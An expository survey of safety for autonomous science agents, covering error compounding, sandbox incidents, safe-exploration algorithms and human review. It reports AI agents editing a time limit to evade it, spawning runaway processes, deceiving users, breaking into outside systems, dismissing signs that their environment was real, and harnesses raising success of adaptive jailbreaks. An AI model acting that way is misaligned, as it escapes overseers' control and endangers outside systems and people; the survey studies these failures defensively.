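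Drug discovery is particularly vulnerable to early errors because each stage starts from the result of the one before. *Mozi* (2026), which describes a drug-discovery agent, gives the example of choosing the wrong variant of a protein at the start. If that variant plays no part in the disease, hours of later computation on molecules that bind to it are worthless, however well the agent does it. Even if each of ten stages has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 60%.

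*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) traced how an error of this kind affected an agent's choice of tests. The agent, a biomedical research system called Biomni running on GPT-6.1 Sol, was given 2,009 compounds. A separate neural network had predicted how likely each compound was to block a channel in heart cells that matters for safety. In one task, the agent had to send the 402 highest-scoring compounds for measurement. In another, it decided whether to test each compound on cells or let it advance without a test. Faults in the state of the prediction tool changed which compounds the agent tested and which it let through.

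The researchers had set both tasks. In the first, the agent ranked compounds by predicted danger and did not score how much it would learn from each measurement. Wrongly advancing a compound without a test is the more worrying outcome, because skipping the test also removes the most direct chance of noticing the mistake.

### The AI Scientist with few restrictions

The AI Scientist does machine-learning research, so all its experiments run on computers. It proposes ideas within the user's chosen subfield, writes the code and runs it. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the original version had minimal sandboxing (few barriers between its code and the rest of the computer). Nobody approved each program before it ran, and some had unwanted results.

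In one run, the system wrote code that launched the system again, and the number of running processes grew out of control until someone intervened. In another, it saved a copy of its progress at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It also sometimes imported unfamiliar software libraries. The researchers recommended running it in an isolated container with restricted internet access and a storage cap.

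The time-limit incident was the only one in which the system tried to get around a rule. The runaway processes and the full disk look more like ordinary programming mistakes, which had larger effects because no one was watching the code as it ran. The freedom to act unsupervised sometimes helped, since in every run that produced a paper, the system had fixed one recurring error without being asked.

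*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells these events in a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers. It argues that designers leave many constraints unstated because people respect them out of common sense, while an AI agent is bound only by what the designers actually built. For example, a time limit does not, in practice, bind an agent that can edit the file containing it.

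One of their stories, from 2002, shows how little intelligence this takes. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies whatever scores best, to configure a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They had removed the capacitors that normally regulate such a circuit. Some of the high-scoring circuits were radio receivers that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody had thought to rule out those signals, and the algorithm found a way to use them with no model of the room and no objective to learn about it.

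The collection is biased because people remember and submit surprising stories. It can show that such behaviour occurs in many kinds of system, but not how often.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of The AI Scientist that could write its own starting code and explore many variants of an experiment in a branching search. The variant that performed best in each stage became the starting point for the next. This rule favors good results, so an experiment that failed but ruled out an important explanation would not be chosen.

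To test whether The AI Scientist's papers could pass peer review, the team obtained approval from a university ethics board and the organisers of the conference workshop. The team filtered the outputs at each stage, so it had some influence over which lines of work continued, but it did not alter the work itself. It submitted three papers. One scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The ethics approval concerned the experiment on reviewers rather than each program that The AI Scientist ran.

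Newer research agents have stronger barriers. *Infinity Machine* (2026), for instance, describes a system that can modify parts of its own software. It runs its code in fresh containers, with the network off by default and a limit on spending. In its ordinary mode, a person must approve any new method it proposes for evaluating its work.

### Whether science agents keep their models' safety behaviour

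Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A science agent usually consists of an existing language model inside a harness, the instructions and software that connect the model to tools and manage its work. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) tested whether a harness changes how a model responds to harmful requests.

The researchers combined four GPT models with five harnesses for chemistry, biology and drug research: CACTUS, ChemToolAgent, Biomni, STELLA and DrugAgent. They gave each combination, and each model on its own, 50 requests to make a chemical more harmful. Some requests were direct, while others were disguised with a scientific persona or the past tense. The researchers made three attempts at each of these and counted a success if any produced a harmful answer. They also used an adaptive attack, which rewords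 a request based on the model's earlier answers.

GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests when asked directly, 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. The table shows each model's range across the five harnesses.

| Model | Direct requests: change with a harness (percentage points) | Adaptive attack: model alone | Adaptive attack: with a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
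| GPT-5.2 | 0 to +70 | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 to +46 | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −2 to +18 | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | −2 to 0 | 2% | 8–30% |

Newer models held up much better against direct requests, and no harness made GPT-6-Luna worse on those. But every harness made the three newer models more vulnerable to the adaptive attack. Results for disguised requests were mixed. For example, CACTUS reduced harmful answers from all four models when requests were phrased in the past tense.

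Lee and colleagues do not know which part of a harness is responsible. It could be the instructions, the extra context, the tools or the repeated calls to the model. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, and the researchers leave expert checks of whether the harmful ones were correct to future work. They ran the adaptive attack only once because of its cost. Even so, GPT-5.5's rise from 2% to at least 38% in every harness is too large for a few misjudged answers to explain.

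The study measured harmful answers to questions that attackers chose. It included no physical experiments, and information gain played no role. Its practical lesson is that a laboratory relying on its agent to refuse dangerous experiments needs to test the agent it will use, and test it again after changing the model, the instructions or the tools.

### A catalogue of agents that overstepped

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* of cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intentions. It currently contains 44 cases, of which 18 come from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

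The list can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave because of how METR chose the cases. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick look. A language-model agent searched for the public cases, and METR kept the ones with enough detail. Anthropic's large share of the list may mostly reflect how much it publishes. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, but it can't rule out much more serious incidents that companies missed or did not report.

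METR scores each of the 44 cases for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception, with Claude Opus 4.7 doing the finer grading within each level of severity. In 25 cases the agent did some of both, and in five it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs. METR therefore concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had applied it. But the sample includes only incidents that somebody caught, so it cannot show that monitoring catches everything.

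### Outside systems in 2026

In 2026, several agents entered or acted on systems outside their assigned tasks. The *ai agent systems* page of the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, lists some of the cases.

- OpenAI models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.
- An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal while working on a research task.
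- Claude models entered real outside systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which had an accidental connection to the internet.
- Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute had set the challenge, deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters to see the full extent of the models' abilities. It had no dedicated system for watching the runs live, and learned of the actions when its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. It found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

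Experts disagree about who or what was at fault. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises the role of the people who equipped the agents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more concerned that agents from several developers repeatedly took unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks each incident had a different cause, but that all of them involved the same failure to monitor the agents.

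Mitchell's explanation covers why the agents attacked something, but not why they went beyond the target. In some of AISI's runs, an agent exceeded its instructions even though it could have completed the task as intended. That supports Hobbhahn's reading, but some of AISI's prompts were misconfigured, so it is harder to tell what the agents had reason to think was allowed.

In its September 2026 assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic reported that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Suppose an agent starts out 95% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees something ten times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the network is real should rise from 5% to about 34%. An agent that explains the evidence away keeps its estimate near 5% and continues with actions that would be harmless in a simulation. Its estimate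 of the damage is then also wrong, as it was for the overconfident agent choosing insulin doses.

### Unreviewed action and curiosity

In most of these cases, nobody could refuse a specific action before it took effect. People set a broad goal, the agent worked out the steps, and someone noticed a problem after the processes had multiplied or the traffic looked strange. Noticing late is sometimes good enough on a computer, where a person can stop the processes and change the passwords, but nobody can undo an injection into a mouse's brain. Reviewing actions beforehand therefore matters most in laboratories, where there is still little public record of serious accidents caused by AI agents.

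None of this is direct evidence about curiosity. An agent looking for a security flaw has to explore, and an observer could easily mistake that for exploring for its own sake. Amayuelas and colleagues would tell the two apart by offering a choice between equally useful actions, but none of the incidents included such a choice. A simpler explanation for the time limits, the radio receiver and the break-ins is that the unexpected route looked like a way to succeed.

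An agent that valued information for its own sake might have behaved better in some of these situations and worse in others. It would have had a reason to find out whether its surroundings were real. But learning that a network was real would not have given it a reason to leave, since a real network probably contains more to discover than a simulated one. Like the curious version of the ceramic agent, it would also have had a reason to keep going after finishing the task.

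## Limiting which experiments an agent may run

The simplest way to discourage an agent from running a dangerous experiment is to lower the experiment's score according to its danger. Designers can also remove the experiment from the agent's options, or have someone else take over when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. All these methods need an estimate of the danger, and how well they work depends largely on where that estimate comes from.

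### Subtracting expected harm from the score

A penalised score takes the form

score(x) = EIG(x) − λ × P(harm | x) × loss

where P(harm | x) is the agent's estimate of the chance that experiment x will do harm, the loss is how bad that harm would be, and λ sets the exchange rate between loss and information. If designers state the loss directly in bits, λ is 1.

For the machine with four possible faults, dismantling gains two bits and the best harmless test gains one. The agent therefore ranks the test above dismantling only if the expected penalty for dismantling exceeds one bit. If the agent is certain that dismantling will ruin the machine, any loss above one bit assigned to ruin is enough. If it puts the chance of ruin at 5%, the loss must exceed 20 bits, and if it puts the chance at 0.1%, the loss must exceed 1,000. The designers choose the loss in advance but the agent supplies the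 probability, so a loss that seems large to the designers can be far too small if the agent thinks ruin is unlikely.

A smaller penalty is enough if the agent plans ahead. An agent that looked two tests ahead was indifferent between dismantling the machine and running A and then A′, so the slightest penalty on dismantling makes it choose the harmless pair. This works only because harmless tests can find the same answer. If A′ were unavailable, the penalty would again have to outweigh a whole bit of information.

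Assigning a finite loss to harm also means that enough information can outweigh it. If ruining a machine counts as a loss of 20 bits, an agent trying to identify which of four faults the machine has would never knowingly ruin it, because the agent can gain at most two bits. An agent with a broader question and 50 bits to gain might. Designers who reuse the same loss for a bigger question therefore weaken the protection.

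Ranking experiments increases the effect of errors in the risk estimates. Suppose 100 equally informative experiments each carry a 5% chance of ruin, and the agent's estimates of that risk vary but average 5%. The agent will pick the experiment with the smallest penalty, which is the one whose risk it has underestimated most.

An agent might also search for gaps in the penalty. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) considers an agent whose reward function people can update through an input terminal. If the agent could gain a very large amount by manipulating those people, it has a strong motive to find loopholes in any penalty for manipulation. Holtman instead adds a balancing term that compensates the agent exactly for each update, so it has nothing to gain from manipulation. In a simulated car factory, an agent without the term spent resources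 lobbying against an unwelcome update whenever lobbying had any effect, while the agent with the term never lobbied.

That remedy doesn't carry over easily to experiments. To compensate an agent for the information it gives up by leaving the machine intact, designers would need to know which experiments to discourage, which is the original problem. So an agent that seeks information still has a motive to look for loopholes in the penalty. For example, if the penalty applies to dismantling the machine, the agent might be able to remove one panel at a time without triggering it.

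### Testing only where a model predicts safety

Designers can instead forbid an experiment, however much information it would yield, unless a model predicts with high confidence that it is safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from an experiment known to be safe and gradually widens the permitted region around it.

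SafeOpt looks for the highest value of some unknown function f, such as a patient's response to treatment, without ever testing a point where f is below a safety threshold h. It models f with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and a margin of error at every untested point. From these it calculates a cautious lower bound, ℓ(x). It also assumes that f cannot change faster than some known rate L. If x is already in the permitted region, a new experiment x′ may join it when

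ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two experiments.

Suppose the ceramic agent's furnace has a pressure limit, f is the margin between the pressure and that limit, and h is zero. At 300 °C the lower bound on the margin is 10 units, and the margin can shrink by at most 0.1 units per degree, so the agent may go up to 400 °C. A run at 400 °C gives a lower bound of 4 units, which allows 440 °C. If the lower bound there is 1 unit, the agent may go to 450 °C, so its steps get shorter as the pressure approaches the limit.

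In each round, SafeOpt identifies the permitted experiments that might turn out to be the best and those that might extend the permitted region. It then runs the one whose result is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers choose, every experiment will be safe and the algorithm will eventually come as close as desired to the best result it can safely reach. This may not be the best result overall, because SafeOpt will not cross a dangerous band of temperatures to find a better result beyond it.

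Sui's team tested SafeOpt on recorded data. In one test it recommended films and had to avoid any that the user would rate below average. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, an ordinary optimiser's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below that threshold, while SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all above it. Across users, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe recommendation. The pattern was similar when it chose among recorded electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, though no rat received a stimulation that SafeOpt had chosen.

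*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) then tested a modified version on a real drone. The algorithm tuned two settings of the drone's position controller, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. None of its 30 experiments fell below the safety threshold, and it found a controller that responded quickly and smoothly. The researchers say a normal optimiser would have started with the combination it knew least about, which made the drone unstable.

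The success on the drone doesn't come with the full guarantee. The formula in Sui's proof requires margins of error of more than 200 standard deviations for an agent on its tenth experiment that accepts a 5% overall chance of failure, even if the experiments so far could have revealed only a little about f. Berkenkamp and colleagues used two standard deviations and dropped the explicit limit on the rate of change. Even if the model is exactly right, a setting that only just qualifies under their rule has about a 2% chance of being unsafe.

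SafeOpt explores in order to optimise, but an agent that explores in order to learn can use the same kind of boundary. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015), one model learns which regions are safe, and an entropy criterion picks the most informative test. The paper gives an upper bound on the probability of failure and tests the method on keeping a simple pendulum upright. SafeOpt widens its safe region in every direction, including directions it already knows to be unpromising, while the method in *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) concentrates on information relevant to the goal. That method also tuned a quadcopter, expanding the safe region less cautiously than SafeOpt does.

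These methods suit problems with a few adjustable settings. For a robot that has to learn long sequences of movements, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent explore whatever its world model is most uncertain about, but only by following policies that would be acceptable under the worst model still consistent with the data. The agent then turns to its task under the same restriction. With high probability, the expected safety penalty of every attempt stays within a limit, although the actual penalty in a single attempt can still exceed it.

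On two standard balancing problems, ActSafe incurred no safety costs while it was learning. Safety costs were incurred by OPAX, which explores without the safety restriction, and by a version of ActSafe that used its best-guess model instead of the worst plausible one. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward. In harder tasks with camera images, it broke the safety limits far less than other methods did, but it still broke them sometimes.

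In those harder tasks, ActSafe measured uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagreed. The agent used this measure both to choose where to explore and to judge which places might be dangerous. If all the networks make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the agent gets no warning.

Any such boundary also protects only against hazards that somebody chose to measure. A threshold for smooth flight, for example, would not rule out a controller that hits a bystander while flying the drone smoothly. The guarantee also depends on danger increasing gradually. If the ceramic gives off a little vapour at 430 °C and more at 440 °C, the agent can detect the trend and stop. But if it gives off nothing until 450 °C and then a lethal amount, the runs below 450 °C give the agent no warning.

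### Keeping to actions that can be undone

If nobody can name a threshold, an agent can instead avoid any action it probably couldn't undo. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety this way. Its agent considers only policies that let it recover, with at least a chosen probability, from any state it visits. Among these policies, it can pursue most existing exploration bonuses. In the faulty machine example, the rule excludes dismantling the machine, and the agent picks A or A′ as before.

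Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding the best policy under this rule is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible in practice for large environments. Their algorithm is efficient because it searches only some of the safe policies, so it may explore less well than the best safe policy would. Sui and colleagues point out that sometimes no policy satisfies the rule.

Later work combines this rule with a safety threshold. The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) allows an action only if the agent predicts that it will stay above the threshold and be able to get back. It needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) covers environments without randomness. It counts a new state as safe if the agent can move from there to a state already known to be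 safe. Its guarantee is therefore not probabilistic, but it still relies on similar actions having similar effects.

If the rule required every change to be reversible, it would end most laboratory work, because heating a sample, for example, often changes it permanently. Designers therefore have to decide which changes count, and the rule doesn't protect against any they leave out. If they count only changes to the furnace, a run that releases toxic vapour is allowed, because the furnace cools down and is ready for the next sample. The rule would also permit an experiment that reveals how to make a virus more contagious, unless designers count changes in what people know.

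Small risks also accumulate. If an agent requires each experiment to be 99.9% likely to be reversible, and the risks are independent, the chance that all of its first 500 experiments are reversible is only about 61%. The agent's estimates of reversibility can also be wrong, because they come from its own world model. For example, an agent that doesn't know a door locks behind it will expect to be able to go back through it.

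### Trying the experiment in simulation

An obvious precaution is to run each experiment in simulation first, where a furnace can explode without hurting anyone. AutoDNA does this to catch faulty instructions. But simulation can't replace the real test. By simulating test A on the faulty machine, an agent learns what each fault would produce, not which fault the machine has. A simulation also includes only the hazards that its makers knew about or that follow from the physics they programmed. If they left out the vapour, the 500 °C run will look harmless every time the agent simulates it.

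As and colleagues observe that real environments rarely match a simulator's assumptions exactly. They suggest using simulations or recorded demonstrations only to supply the first few safe policies, from which the agent then expands cautiously in the real world. In their camera-based tasks, the agent first practiced for 200,000 steps in which safety violations did not count against it. These steps made up less than 5% of the data it eventually collected, but they drastically reduced later violations. In a real laboratory, this practice would have to take place where mistakes were harmless.

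Cohen and colleagues compare such a place to childhood. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that the child could break an arm but not a neck, and hope the child's judgement is good enough by the time the protection ends. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, doubt that this is enough for a machine, because a general enough agent will eventually meet situations its training never covered. They argue that it should be able to ask someone for help in those situations.

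### Handing control to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee as an alternative to the agents in their theorem, which try everything and end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee never explores on its own initiative. At each step it either takes the action it estimates will earn the most reward or lets a mentor choose. The mentor could be a person or another program, and needs to be safe but not particularly skilled.

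The agent keeps two sets of hypotheses. One covers the environment, and Mentee updates it after every step. The other covers the mentor's policy, and Mentee updates it only after watching the mentor act. Before each step, it works out how much it would expect to learn about both by handing over control for one step, for two steps, and so on. The probability of handing over is

β = Σₘ Σₖ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min(1, η × Vₘₖ / m)

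where m is the length of the handover and k runs from 0 to m − 1. Vₘₖ is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control, and η is a constant that sets how readily it defers.

For example, suppose η is 0.1. If one step by the mentor is expected to yield two bits, the term for m = 1 is ½ × 0.2, which adds 10 percentage points to the probability of deferring. If two steps are expected to yield three bits, and the same was true one step earlier, the two terms for m = 2 together add another 2.5 points. Because the sum includes the recent past, a promising handover stays in it for as long as the handover would take to complete. The weights add up to 1, so Mentee is certain to defer only if every possible handover is expected to yield a lot of information.

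Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among Mentee's hypotheses, that Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, and that it discounts the distant future. Under these assumptions, they prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, because Mentee has only a finite amount of information to gain. They also prove that Mentee's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict how well the mentor would do, and it would detect if its own plan were worse.

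The researchers tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares with reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 three times in four. A trap gave −30 on every step forever, and each square had a 20% chance of containing one. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor. It also earned more than Inq, BayesExp and an agent that used Thompson sampling (acting for a while as if one randomly chosen hypothesis were true), all of which explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

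Of the four agents, only Mentee had help from someone who knew where the traps were, so the experiment mainly shows the value of that help. It doesn't show that information gain is a good way to decide when to ask for it. A fairer test of that would compare Mentee with an agent that deferred on every fifteenth step.

One reason to doubt the rule is that it counts learning the mentor's habits as much as learning about the world. Mentee began with four equally likely possibilities for what each square contained, or about 200 bits of uncertainty over the grid. It also considered 15 possible habits for the mentor on each square, which added about 391 bits. Much of what Mentee could learn from a handover was therefore about the habits of a mentor that moved at random.

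Mentee also defers to its mentor least when it is confidently wrong. In the insulin example, a mentor who would give the small test dose next adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance of deferring for an agent with accurate beliefs, but only 0.4 points for the overconfident agent, which needs the mentor more.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that although Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, poor predictions could still lead it into disaster when it acts for reward. They prefer to let the agent act and have the mentor block dangerous actions if the mentor can reliably recognise them as they come up. Mentee is meant for cases where the mentor can't. For example, a pilot may never have tried a complicated, fatal sequence of switches simply because it is unfamiliar, and might not realise it was dangerous if an agent proposed it. An agent that copied the pilot would avoid the sequence,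 even though asking the pilot to approve it might not prevent it.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In a 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues model an agent that decides whether to ask a mentor what to do based on how familiar its situation is. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving is the product of these probabilities. The agent must ask less and less often as time goes on.

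The paper's first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that meets this condition is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each one, either of two actions may be the safe one, and the answer for one section says nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent has to act a million times but asks only 1,000 questions. In at least nine tenths of the sections, it never learns which action is safe, so it guesses wrong about half the time. In the paper's construction, a wrong guess has an average chance of one in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000.

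The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn. The agent mostly follows such an algorithm, but before acting it checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the check keeps each one small. The check works because the method assumes that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, shrinks to zero over time, as does the rate at which it asks.

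An agent can easily avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. It compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so if the agent falls into a pit, the reward it loses on every later step counts against it. Mentee's guarantee is weaker because it compares Mentee with the mentor only from Mentee's current state onward.

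However, the agent becomes independent slowly. The number of questions it asks grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table leaves out constants, so it shows only how the number of questions grows with n.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps spent asking after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
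|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

A chemical reaction can easily have ten relevant conditions. Plaut's team says the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggests that a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions the agent asks. The algorithm also requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, but reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. If the agent's description of a patient leaves out insulin sensitivity, a sensitive patient will look just like the last hundred patients, so the agent won't ask about them.

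The theorems' guarantees are also all relative to the mentor. An agent that matches a mentor who doesn't know about the vapour will release it about as often as the mentor would. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to abandon an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

People also often learn about danger from bad experiences that stop short of disaster. Plaut and colleagues mention someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but survivable food poisoning. Their model doesn't include this kind of learning, and such learning wouldn't help with hazards where the first mistake can't be undone.

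### Agents that are too cautious to learn

Every limit in this family can also be too strict. The AIXIjs agent that was 99% sure of traps on the neighbouring squares never moved, whereas an agent that sought only information would have stepped onto one because it expected to learn 0.08 bits. Adding a penalty would keep this second agent still too, since any loss above about 0.08 bits outweighs what it expects to learn. A rule that required 95% confidence in safety would also stop the agent from moving, so it would never collect the evidence that could satisfy the rule.

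Designers can cause milder versions of this by accident. If they assume that the furnace's safety margin might shrink by one unit per degree instead of a tenth of a unit, the agent's first step from 300 °C takes it to 310 °C instead of 400 °C. Berkenkamp and colleagues had to allow their drone to perform slightly worse than it did with its starting controller. If they had required it to perform at least as well, the algorithm could not have classified any neighbouring settings as safe and would have stayed where it began.

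A mentor can break the deadlock. If Mentee feared the neighbouring squares but expected its mentor to step onto one, the expected information gain of 0.08 bits would give it about a one-in-250 chance of deferring to the mentor at each step, not counting anything it might learn about the mentor. Eventually the mentor would step onto the square, nothing bad would happen, and Mentee would revise its beliefs. But if the mentor had the same unfounded fear, neither would try the squares, and Mentee would still meet its guarantee of doing at least as well as the mentor.

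## Human review before an experiment runs

Technical limits protect against hazards that somebody has measured or modelled. A person who examines an experiment before it runs, and can refuse it, may notice other hazards. But review takes time, and its value depends on which experiments the reviewers see and how much they know about each one.

### What a reviewer can catch

An agent's score for an experiment depends only on its hypotheses and predictions, so a reviewer's most useful questions are about what the score leaves out. These include whether the people in a study would agree to take part if they knew about it, whether the laboratory holds a licence for the material, whether someone could use the result to build a weapon, and who else in the building could be exposed to anything released into the air.

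A chemist reviewing the ceramic agent's plan might know about the toxic vapour above 450 °C and refuse the 500 °C run. The chemist might also notice that the agent doesn't need that run, because any temperature between 400 and 600 °C divides the four hypotheses in the same way. A run at 430 °C would also yield one bit, without the vapour. But 430 °C is close to the lower limit, and a furnace that ran 40 degrees cool would mislead the agent, so the laboratory should check the sensor first.

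Reviewers can also spot questions that aren't worth asking. When the research institute Ai2 worked with researchers at Providence, an American health system, AutoDiscovery produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until experts added context.

A reviewer who doesn't know about the vapour will approve the 500 °C run. Mentee was designed with this problem in mind, so its mentor acts instead of approving the agent's proposals.

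### One approval for a whole campaign

A laboratory at the University of Toronto has tried having a person approve a set of limits once and then letting the agent work within them. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) describe a plate of 28 small wells, most of them holding different recipes for making a dye. People prepared the plate, which they had designed with the agent's help. The agent decided the order in which to measure the wells, interpreted the results and chose which measurements to repeat. It did not rank measurements by expected information gain (EIG).

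Before the campaign, a researcher approved its objective, the measure of success, the instrument settings, the wells the agent could use and the number of measurements. A separate switch allowed the agent to start. Every request then passed through software checks that the agent could not bypass.

These checks blocked or deferred 12 requests. Eleven were duplicates or clashed with other work, such as a request to measure a well already in the queue. In the other, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had turned on the switch. After the refusal, the agent posted its request for the researcher to consider.

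About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 measurements, the researcher raised it to 30 so that every well would be measured. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the database and skipped the approval step. Nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign. The checks covered only whether a request was within the limits and the instrument was free, so they would have allowed a measurement on a dangerous chemical.

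Approved limits can also change how an agent explores. Liu and colleagues replayed the recorded data to the agent with different measurement budgets. With a tight budget, it typically found the best recipe at about its seventh measurement. In the one replay that allowed all 28 measurements, it worked through the plate in order and found the best recipe on its 21st.

### A procedure for riskier experiments

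Before a riskier experiment, the agent should submit more than a request. For the 500 °C run, the form might look like this:

| What the agent submits | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the structure change above or below 500 °C? |
| Predicted outcomes | Old structure 50%, new structure 50% |
| EIG | 1 bit |
| Alternatives | Any other temperature between 400 and 600 °C, also 1 bit |
| Worst case | The sample cracks and damages the furnace |
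| Permanent changes | The sample's structure |
| Means of stopping | Cut the power, then wait two hours for the furnace to cool |

Reviewers can use the expected information gain and the alternatives to judge what would be lost by refusing the experiment, which in this case is nothing. The agent's worst case leaves out the vapour because the agent has no information about it, so reviewers should write down their own worst case before reading the agent's. Someone who knew about the vapour would also see that cutting the power would not recover it.

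The laboratory then sorts proposals by risk. It should judge risk from facts it can check itself, such as the materials, equipment and people involved. If it relied on the agent's estimate of the danger, an overconfident agent would send its most dangerous proposals to the quickest review.

| Risk | Example | Who approves | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Running tests A and A′ on the faulty machine | The scientist in charge | A fixed number of tests |
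| Medium | Heating an unfamiliar ceramic, or dismantling the machine | The scientist and a safety officer | One experiment, or a narrow range |
| High | Giving a patient insulin, or altering a virus | The relevant committee | One detailed protocol |

King recommends a "responsibility map" that specifies in advance who may authorise each class of experiment, who can suspend the system and who investigates failures. Approval creates only an illusion of accountability unless the approver has enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene.

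The log should include every proposal, even those that reviewers refused. It should record the agent's predictions, the approver's name, the version of each model and tool, the command, and what the equipment did. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that existing ways of verifying experiments were not designed for systems that make thousands of decisions without people.

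Outsiders often lack the information they need to reproduce a research system's runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the necessary random seeds or execution records. The teams may keep better records than they publish, so these figures are weak evidence of what their own reviewers could see.

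Approval should lapse on a fixed date, when the agent has used its agreed number of tests, or if someone changes the agent's model or harness. It should also lapse after a surprising result. Since the agent has submitted its predictions, software can pause the work when a result arrives that the agent considered less than 1% likely. Such a result suggests that the agent's hypotheses are incomplete, in which case its worst case may be incomplete too. The pause would not catch every gap. In the loose-cable example, tests A and A′ gave readings that the agent considered likely.

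### Ethics boards and other committees

Universities already review many experiments before they start. The table describes three kinds of committee under American rules.

| Committee | What it reviews | What it asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Research on people | Are the risks reasonable, and do people consent? | Long-range harm from applying the findings |
| Biosafety committee | Work with engineered or synthetic genetic material | Are the containment and training adequate? | Hazards outside biology |
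| Animal-care committee | Research on animals | Is there a less painful alternative? | Some privately funded work |

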